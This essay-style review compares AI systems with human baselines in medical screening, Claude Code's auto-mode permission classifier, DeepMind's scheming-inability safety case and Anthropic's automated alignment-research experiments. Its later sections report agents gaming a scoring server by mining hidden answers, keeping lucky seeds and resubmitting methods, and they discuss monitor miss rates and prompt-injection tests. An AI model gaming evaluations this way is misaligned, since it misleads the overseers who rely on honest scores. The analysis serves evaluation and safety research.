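The drop of 6 percentage points on days without AI is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). It shows how deployment can lower the human baseline. Someone who compared days with and without AI would credit the system with a gain of 2.9 points, but results with AI were 3.1 points lower than the doctors' results before they had it. Either of these smaller differences could be due to chance.

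Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may have inflated the gains reported in earlier trials. They cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points on average. Nobody knows whether the doctors in those trials also got worse at working without AI, but if their unaided detection had fallen by 6 points, that would account for about three quarters of the gain.

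The drop may have other explanations. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients also changed, partly because Poland suspended its national screening programme. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but they had no record of how long each doctor spent looking.

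Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) list further criticisms in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. The most telling is that the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall. Doctors who had lost their skill would probably miss some of these dangerous growths too, unless the growths are so obvious that even a distracted doctor notices them.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (any such growth) of at least 5 mm:

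| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI clearly helped the inexperienced doctors. After adjusting for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI, which would make it more a habit of relaxing than a loss of skill. The Norwegian figures also leave out small polyps, which may be what the Polish doctors were missing. With only 13 doctors, the trial may have been too small to detect a moderate decline.

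A similar effect could have weakened the control group in the Swedish mammography trial if its radiologists had come to rely on AI, but there is little sign of this. The two Swedish radiologists detected 73.8% of cancers, and Danish radiologists working without AI between 2014 and 2018 detected 73.9%. This is only a rough check because the countries and patients differ, but any trial can make a similar one if somebody recorded how people performed before they started using AI.

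Losing some unaided skill can be acceptable. Suppose doctors detect 80% of tumours alone and 90% with AI, but daily use lowers their unaided rate to 70%. If the system is unavailable for 5% of patients, they will still detect 89% overall. The loss matters more if the doctors' job is to catch the AI's mistakes, since that takes the skill they are losing. Margondai and colleagues report that in aviation, automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. They also point to classroom studies in which calculators improved students' problem-solving, so skill loss is not inevitable.

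### The case for testing teams

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should move from testing AI against people to testing the two together. Besides the quality of the result, they would measure whether users rely on the AI when they should, how much users learn, and how well the team recovers from misunderstandings. They cite work by Bansal and colleagues showing that the most accurate AI system does not always produce the best team, because people may find its mistakes harder to predict.

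Part of their argument is economic. They think tests in which AI competes with people encourage companies to build replacements for workers, which could increase inequality and leave people with less power. That is plausible but hard to test, and companies have strong reasons to automate work whatever researchers measure. The case for team tests doesn't depend on this argument, because a hospital that intends to give AI to its doctors needs to know how they perform with it.

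Testing AI with real users is slow and expensive. A company can run a new model on thousands of written cases overnight, while the Swedish trial took years. Kulveit and colleagues propose that developers use cheap tests of AI alone for every new version, simulated users to improve how it works with people, and real participants before deployment. They concede that simulated users probably show less fatigue and bias than real ones. Fatigue and bias cause many of the problems that arise when people work with AI, so the simulations could miss the problems they are supposed to find.

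Tests of teams also need a group in which the AI works alone, or nobody can calculate synergy. The Swedish trial had no such group, so it can't show how much the radiologists contributed. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, that did test AI alone. AI with one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% interval 0% to 9% more), and AI alone found 2% fewer (from 7% fewer to 4% more). The radiologist therefore probably added something, but AI alone came close enough to two radiologists that a country with very few radiologists might reasonably consider it.

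## Automatic checks on AI agents compared with human approval

In a hospital, AI usually advises and a person decides, whereas an AI coding agent does the work itself and a person is supposed to check it. Coding agents carry out programming tasks by reading and editing files and running commands on the user's computer. A bad command can delete work, publish a password or shut down a company's website, so these agents commonly ask the user before they do anything risky.

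In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, announced that an automatic check would by default replace most of the agent's requests for human approval. Part of its argument was that people check these requests poorly. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests. In an experiment, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the automatic check caught 89%.

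### How auto mode works

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's manual mode makes the agent stop before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, so that the user can approve or reject them. Someone who works with the agent all day may face hundreds of these prompts. This leads to approval fatigue, where people pay less attention the more often they have to approve routine actions.

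Auto mode hands most of these decisions to a classifier, a second AI model that judges whether an action is safe. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes the process:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, go ahead unchecked. So do edits to files inside the project, which users can review later.
2. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It first gives a quick yes or no, and leans towards blocking.
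3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier looks at the action again, reasoning step by step, and either confirms the block or lifts it.
4. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. This makes it harder for the agent's arguments, or instructions hidden in a web page, to lead the classifier to a bad decision.

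In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of the code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. Auto mode should block this because the request was vague and the deletion would be permanent.

In March the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It also missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, usually because it treated something the user had said as permission. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In each of the 52 cases, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

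Anthropic has since improved the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on artificial examples that the safety company Apollo Research used to attack it. But Anthropic warns in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test that predates the August version, found a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

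### What a 97% approval rate shows

A 97% approval rate is weak evidence by itself that many users click without reading. Anthropic thinks the rate suggests they do, which is plausible, but a careful reviewer could also approve nearly everything. If 5 of every 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of all prompts. The classifier, which does not get tired, let through 99.6% of ordinary actions in March.

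Still, users' approvals are a poor guide to what they want. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, since these may reflect fatigue. How much people scrutinized the agent also depended on time pressure and their trust in it.

Users' settings are better evidence that permission prompts don't work. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found a similar pattern in 290 reports of problems with agents. User review played a part in 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had turned on automatic approval.

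Even a mediocre classifier is an improvement for someone who has switched off all checks, but users who have chosen their own default keep it unless they agree to change. The new default mainly affects people who never changed the setting and were still getting prompts, so the case for it depends on how well those people review the actions they are asked to approve.

### One dangerous command each

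Anthropic's main evidence on this is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research company. The testers knew it only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, while the classifier blocked 937.

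Anthropic also says that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either could stop a command, the two together would have caught

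(137 + 800 + 6) ÷ 1,053 = 89.6%

The classifier alone caught 89.0%. Adding the tester would have raised that by only 0.6 percentage points, while adding the classifier to the tester would have raised the tester's rate by 76 points.

The testers and the classifier also tended to miss the same commands. Testers rejected 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, which were the ones that needed a second check. If the two sets of errors had been independent, testers and classifier together would have caught 90.5%, slightly more than they did.

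Neither result measures false alarms. A reviewer who rejected every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. The classifier had a low false alarm rate in March, so it probably didn't get its score this way, but the announcement gives no newer rate for the classifier and none for the testers.

### Testers with nothing to lose

The sample is large enough that the testers' true rate is probably between 12% and 16%. A larger uncertainty is whether they behaved like developers guarding their own work. The project was artificial, so a tester who approved a command that deleted everything would lose nothing. Some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage, in which case approving was sensible. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

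Fatigue explains only part of the testers' failure to catch dangerous commands. They caught about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Since they missed about 83% even when fresh, regular breaks would not have solved the problem. The decline may also partly reflect a change in who was being measured, if people who clicked quickly saw more prompts.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether everyone read about one prompt in seven, or one tester in seven read every prompt and the rest read none. In the second case, the careful minority would be better off without auto mode if it replaced their own checking. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

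Other experiments suggest that people can do much better. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, using one of four approval screen designs. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

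| Reviewers | Share of requests they should have stopped | Share of those they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One planted command per session | 13.6% |
| Yan's participants, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, ordinary prompt | Half | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, best screen | Half | 75.8% |

These figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks differed. People look harder when half the requests are bad. Real dangers are much rarer, so Anthropic's experiment is more realistic in this respect. But the range of results shows that 13.6% is the result for one group using one kind of prompt, not a general limit on human attention.

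Developers working on their own projects would be a fairer baseline than the testers, but they would have to catch six and a half times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier. If they caught four times as many, they would still catch only 54%.

Auto mode also gives agents more chances to attempt dangerous commands, since they can work longer without stopping. Anthropic says business customers who adopted it complete about 25% more code changes. If the number of dangerous attempts rose by the same percentage, the classifier would still let through far fewer than the testers did. At the miss rates in the experiment, agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before the classifier let through more than the testers did.

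### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in practice, using flagged sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions had been flagged by its safety systems and came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how much harm each session had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

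This avoids the artificial setting of the tester study but introduces selection effects. Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic's documentation suggests manual mode for sensitive work. If people follow that advice, manual sessions will involve live databases more often, and mistakes in them will do more damage, whether a person or an automatic check reviews the commands.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose users run 100,000 sessions in each mode. The safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, of which 63 did serious harm, and 3,000 auto mode sessions, of which 72 did. These numbers match Anthropic's percentages, yet auto mode had more seriously harmful sessions overall. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode. If auto mode sessions were more than 2.6 times as likely to be flagged, auto mode's advantage would disappear.

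Comparing rates of harm per session probably puts auto mode at a disadvantage, because its sessions tend to run longer and so offer more opportunities for harm. A rate per action would make it look better.

The grading is harder to assess. A model can apply the same scale to every session, while tired human graders might not. But if the grading model misses the same dangers as the classifier, it will undercount harm, especially in auto mode. Having people grade a sample of sessions without knowing which mode each came from would help settle this.

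The staggered launch could provide a better comparison. Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans on 14 August, and for large companies later. If auto mode prevents harm, serious incidents should have fallen first among individual and team customers.

Anthropic says that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested, but it published no human results for some of these tests. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, made 720 attempts to hijack each of several Claude models with malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading, and none succeeded in auto mode. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks off. Because the models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks, the test provides little evidence about how well auto mode's classifier works, and it didn't measure human reviewers at all.

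In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to approve everything doesn't keep them safe. But he points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on hidden instructions. He would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm. This is a strong alternative because it doesn't depend on a person or a classifier spotting the bad command. Anthropic agrees that isolating an agent this way is safe, but says it takes a lot of upkeep and doesn't work when the agent needs the network.

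### Better ways to ask people

Users reject only 3% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them. The 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangers, since a user may reject a safe plan because they want a different feature. But it suggests that people engage more with a question about what they want than with a line of code.

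*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some agents already ask users to approve a plan instead of each step. The most common kind of approval prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives users the least information. For example, a short command that runs a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

After a person approves a plan, the agent may still do something that wasn't in it. A classifier could check each step against the approved plan, so that the person and the classifier each do the part they seem to do better. The tester study had no group that worked this way, so it doesn't show how this would compare with auto mode.

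Hossain and colleagues tried to improve the approval prompts. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so an ordinary prompt doesn't reveal the problem. Their best screen shows the user's original instruction next to a statement that the file contains data from the invoices.

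Volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when shown an ordinary prompt, 32.5% when shown a complete log of what the agent had done, and 24.2% when shown the best screen. The difference between the log and the best screen could be due to chance, but the overall improvement is large. With the best screen, though, approvals of legitimate requests also fell from 91.7% to 85.8%, and the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. Someone with 100 prompts a day would spend 55 minutes reviewing them instead of 27.

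*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewer fatigue and finds that a system that asks for approval more often can be less safe. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, four of them dangerous. A reviewer who has to judge all 100 catches 14% of the dangerous ones, or about half of one on average. If software passes on only the 20 riskiest actions, including three of the dangerous ones, and a more alert reviewer catches 60% of those three, the average rises to 1.8.

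Yan's study shows how human approval can let through actions that an automatic check has flagged. In one group, a model reviewed the 18 actions first and referred ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the request. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. If the model had blocked all ten instead, it would have stopped those seven, along with three actions that the task required.

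Another group wrote rules in advance for actions such as spending money or deleting files. They stopped only 40% of the unrequested actions, while people who approved each action separately stopped more. Most of those who wrote rules had chosen "ask me" and then said yes when asked.

Many users have no access to the better designs. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found that commercial agents often offer only constant prompts or an AI reviewer that users can barely control. Auto mode looks very good compared with constant prompts, but nobody has yet tested it against the best achievable human process, which is a harder baseline.

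### High-stakes changes

Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. This seems odd at first if people catch 14% of dangerous commands and the classifier catches 89%, because the classifier would then seem most necessary for the most important commands.

The advice makes sense if the reviewer is unlike the testers. An engineer who checks three commands before a major change, knowing what each could break, has little in common with a tester on the sixtieth prompt of an artificial project. If a mistake would do a thousand times as much harm as usual, spending a few minutes on checking is also worthwhile, even if it seldom finds a problem.

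Using both checks is sensible for such changes. In Claude Code, users can write a rule that certain tools always require their approval, and auto mode doesn't override it. A company could require approval for anything that touches its live database and leave the rest to the classifier.

### Human oversight in law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it, and they must stay alert to automation bias. EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses like hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Ordinary coding isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 doesn't generally apply to auto mode.

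In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the researcher Ben Green compared 41 such policies with the evidence on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies call for. The policies can then do harm, because they make a flawed algorithm seem safe and shift the blame for its mistakes to the person who was supposed to catch them.

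The tester study supports Green's premise, at least for repetitive approvals. The problem also extends beyond routine clicking. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which data analysts went along with an AI agent's randomly assigned preference on 86% of analytical decisions.

But Green draws a very different conclusion from Anthropic's. He wants a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve it. If people can't check a system's decisions, we can let another AI check them or not use the system for those decisions. Evidence of human failure doesn't settle which is better. An automatic check is clearly enough for a coding agent on a hobby project. Green's demand is much more reasonable for an algorithm that decides who gets welfare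 payments, because the people affected did not choose the system and may be unable to undo its mistakes.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They distinguish between checking single decisions as they happen and monitoring a system over time to redesign it. Monitoring can help when checking every decision is impractical. A person who can't usefully read 300 commands a day could still review a weekly sample of the commands the classifier allowed and change its rules.

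### DeepMind's comparison with employees

Google DeepMind used people as a baseline in another way, in a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm through scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.

Part of the argument runs as follows:

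1. Companies' ordinary oversight of their employees has been enough to stop all but the most skilled from sabotaging the company.
2. An AI system under similar oversight would therefore need the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm.
3. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks such stealth.
4. So it can't cause severe harm by scheming.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning openly. However, they called the comparison with employees an "intuitive analogy" and found that it had no worked examples, case studies or data behind it.

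They also gave counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past the ordinary controls without anyone needing to hide it.

The CrowdStrike case is the better example of the two, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could also reply that both cases were accidents, while its argument concerns deliberate sabotage, which colleagues might notice during the planning. But a saboteur could make the same change as a careless engineer and do the same damage. If ordinary oversight lets through a disastrous accident, it can also let through sabotage that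 looks like an accident.

The reviewers' objection shows that step 2 needs evidence about the particular controls Gemini 2.5 Pro would face, such as who reviews its code and how often they catch a planted fault. A study like Anthropic's, but with experienced engineers reviewing changes to real systems, would be a good start on gathering that evidence. The objection doesn't show that the model was dangerous.

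### AI as a second layer

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an imperfect AI check should be judged by how much it improves safety when added to the people already doing the job, rather than by whether it is safe by itself. He criticizes LabSafety Bench, a laboratory safety test whose creators concluded that current models were unsafe to use in labs because none identified more than 70% of hazards.

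Suppose a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI system notices 70%. If their errors are independent, both miss a hazard

0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the time

so together they catch 94%. An AI system that is worse than the person still removes most of the remaining danger. With a tired researcher who notices only half of the hazards, the pair would catch 85%.

This is a good answer to anyone who would reject a second check merely because it is imperfect, but the calculation assumes that the two checks miss hazards independently. If the AI system caught only hazards that the researcher had also seen, the two together would still catch only 80%. In Anthropic's experiment, the errors overlapped slightly.

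The calculation also assumes that people stay as careful as before, though Radpour acknowledges that they may become complacent. By his figures, if errors are independent, the researcher's own rate would have to fall from 80% to 33% before the two together did worse than the researcher had done alone. That is a large drop, but Anthropic's testers were well below 33% without any AI system to rely on.

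Frequent false alarms cause fatigue, which makes people miss hazards. Radpour treats a false alarm as a minor nuisance compared with a missed hazard, which is right only for a single alarm. In March, the quick first stage of Anthropic's classifier wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. Sending each of those flags to the user would have brought back a steady stream of pointless prompts. The slower second stage reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate on the 52 dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%.

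## AI agents compared with human alignment researchers

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and check that they do. In two experiments that Anthropic published in 2026, teams of AI agents scored higher at this work than human researchers. Alignment researchers have far more ideas than they have time to test, so agents that could do some of the work would be very useful. Whether the experiments show that agents are better than people at alignment research depends on what the people were asked to do.

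### Weak teachers and strong students

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported an experiment on a problem that may become important as AI improves. People may one day have to train AI systems that are more capable than they are, and they will make mistakes when they judge those systems' answers. Weak-to-strong supervision imitates this situation, with a small AI model in place of the person:

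1. The small model, called the weak teacher, labels a set of examples. In the main test, it judged which of two chatbot replies was better, and it was often wrong.
2. A larger and more capable model, the student, trains on the teacher's labels.
3. The researchers test the student on new examples for which they know the right answers.

The student may copy the teacher's mistakes, or it may use what it already knows to see past them. To find out how well it could have done, the researchers also train the same student on correct labels, and its score then is the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that a training method closes:

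PGR = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 64.6% of the time has a PGR of

(64.6 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.23

and one that is right 79.4% of the time has a PGR of

(79.4 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.97

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four known methods, and the best method reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then reached 0.97 in five more days.

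Some of the agents' methods were quite simple. One with a PGR of 0.68 first trained the student on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about. It then continued on all the examples, but changed the student more slowly so that the doubtful labels would do less damage.

### Seven days and 800 agent-hours

The two sides had different jobs and different resources:

| | Two researchers | Nine agents |
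|---|---|---|
| Task | Tune four known methods | Invent, test and combine any methods |
| Starting point | Earlier papers | The researchers' code for the known methods |
| Time | 7 days | 5 days, 800 agent-hours in total |
| Cost | Not reported | About $18,000 |
| Scores on the test data | Not reported how often | As often as they liked |
| Best PGR | 0.23 | 0.97 |

The difference in effort is smaller than it looks. If both researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours in total. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid the researchers in its second experiment, their time would cost about $17,000, nearly as much as the agents.

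The difference in task is a bigger problem. The researchers' result shows how well existing methods work after a week of tuning, not what two researchers could achieve in a week if they were free to invent something better. They also had less reason than the agents to get a high score, because a study of a new system looks more impressive if the baseline is low. That doesn't mean they held back, but a baseline is more convincing when the people who produce it want it to be high.

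Part of the agents' lead over the human baseline came from human guidance. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that look inside the model. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these directions quickly settled on similar ideas but still reached a PGR of almost three times the human baseline of 0.23, or a little under 0.7.

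The agents' most serious advantage was that they could send predictions to a server and get back a PGR score an unlimited number of times. Researchers normally use one set of data, called a validation set, to choose between methods, and save a test set for a single check at the end. Wen and colleagues admit that unlimited scoring turned their test set into a validation set.

The agents took advantage of this. Some tried many random starting points for training and kept the luckiest. Others found patterns in the data that gave away the answers without the teacher's help, or used the scoring server to work out some of the hidden answers. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. The 0.97 result therefore came from a process in which people checked the agents' work, and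 the $18,000 cost doesn't include those people's time.

### Other datasets and a production model

A method that scored well because of luck or quirks of the test data should fail on different data. The researchers therefore tried two of the agents' best methods on two new tasks, judging whether maths solutions and code were correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods themselves.

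The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still about twice the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code, because it relied on what the student could already do without training, and the student was weaker at judging code. The score of 0.94 on maths is the study's best evidence that the agents had found something useful, since a method that did well on the chat data only by luck would be unlikely to come so close to the ceiling on another task.

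These experiments used small models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. The method improved the score by 0.5 points, which was too small to distinguish from random variation.

In their own account, the researchers identify the method Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4 as one with a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.78 on the chat data, not the one with 0.97. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* nevertheless reports that the winning method's results "vanished in production", and Anthropic also describes the method it tried as the agents' most effective. The researchers suspect that it failed because they asked the larger model for its preferences too simply, which gave the method little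 useful information.

One attempt with one method is weak evidence that the agents' ideas don't work at scale, especially when that method wasn't their best. But the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to use these methods in production, and so far nobody has shown that any of them helps there.

### Ten ways for a model to misbehave

The second experiment had a larger human baseline and stronger safeguards against cheating. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models. These included sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), deception, and giving in to jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training).

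For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour, got the model's scores on three to five benchmarks (standard tests), and tried again. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

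The score on each benchmark resembles PGR, with the untrained model in place of the weak teacher and a perfect score in place of the ceiling:

gap closed = (trained model − untrained model) ÷ (perfect score − untrained model)

The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the root. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gets

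(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.40

whereas the ordinary average would be 57%. If a method fails to improve even one benchmark, its total is zero. Methods also scored zero if they clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

This is a sensible way to reward broad improvements, but it disadvantages anyone who gets only one try. An agent whose method scored zero could see which benchmark caused the zero and fix the problem.

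### Thirty untested ideas

The human researchers got only one try. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and all had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method in a web form. They could use AI to search for papers and help with the writing, but the idea had to be their own. A second expert reviewed each proposal, and Chen's team then wrote the code, trained the model three times and scored it.

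The researchers never saw a score or ran any code. This would be a strange test of ability for most kinds of research. People training a model with a new method for the first time often find that the settings are wrong or that the method has an unexpected side effect, and they fix the problem on the next attempt.

The agents still won on all seven failures. The charts in the version released at launch, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, give these shares of the gap closed:

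| Failure | Human ideas | Best human idea | Agents' best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | 68% | 82% |
| Power seeking | 1 | 23% | 41% |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 26% |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 67% |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 15% | 79% |
| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 60% |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0% | 96% |

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, and reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the user wants. The human figures leave out the check for damage to general abilities. The best idea on power seeking failed that check, so the table slightly overstates the human results.

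Five agents with constant feedback needed 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea, which its author had never tested. On jailbreaks, they needed 14.5 hours. This suggests that much of the agents' advantage came from repeated attempts, and that their first ideas were not much better than people's.

### The best of 150

Each of the agents' results in the table is the best of roughly 150 methods. Every score is partly luck, and the highest-scoring method tends to be a lucky one, so reporting only the best score makes the method look better than it is.

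Suppose each of 150 methods really closes 50% of the gap, and the measured scores have a typical error of 4 percentage points, which is plausible for a handful of benchmarks with about 200 questions each. Most scores will fall between 42% and 58%, but the highest of the 150 will average about 61%. The highest of four scores would average only about 54%. A team with 150 attempts would therefore seem to beat a team with four by six or seven points, even though its methods were no better.

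Trying many methods also helps because some are better than others. Suppose the methods' true results average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the scores have the same error as before. The highest of 150 scores will then be about 79%, and the method with that score will really close about 75% of the gap. About 25 points of its apparent 29-point lead over the average method are therefore real, and the other 4 are luck.

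On these assumptions, luck could account for perhaps half of the agents' 14-point leads on deception and sycophancy, but very little of their leads on jailbreaks and prompt injection, which were more than 50 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' figure is "biased upwards" for this reason. The simplest correction would be to train the winning method several more times and report the average of the new scores.

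Some agents also detected the effect. A monitoring model flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of them an agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a better score by chance. The reported results include none of the 39 attempts.

How far people trail the agents also depends on which human score is used. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the announcement, includes a chart on deception in which the agents close 85% of the gap and people close 20%. The first figure is the average of the agents' best results over several runs, and the second is the average of all six human ideas. Anthropic also says Claude's best method on deception was 20% better than the best human proposal. Both statements are accurate, but a reader who saw only the chart would think the agents were more than four times as good. Comparing the best of 150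 with the average of six mostly measures the benefit of choosing from a long list.

### Tests the agents had not seen

The researchers kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. On all ten, the agents' top method did better than the untrained model. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The researchers also tested the models with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations that might lead another to misbehave, and a judge scores the resulting conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The agents' methods improved on the untrained model for almost every failure. Because the researchers hadn't used Petri to choose between those methods, this is good independent evidence that the agents changed the models' behaviour in a general way.

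The agents had several benchmarks to improve at once, which matters a lot. When Chen and colleagues gave a team only one benchmark for prompt injection, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and made the model worse on a third.

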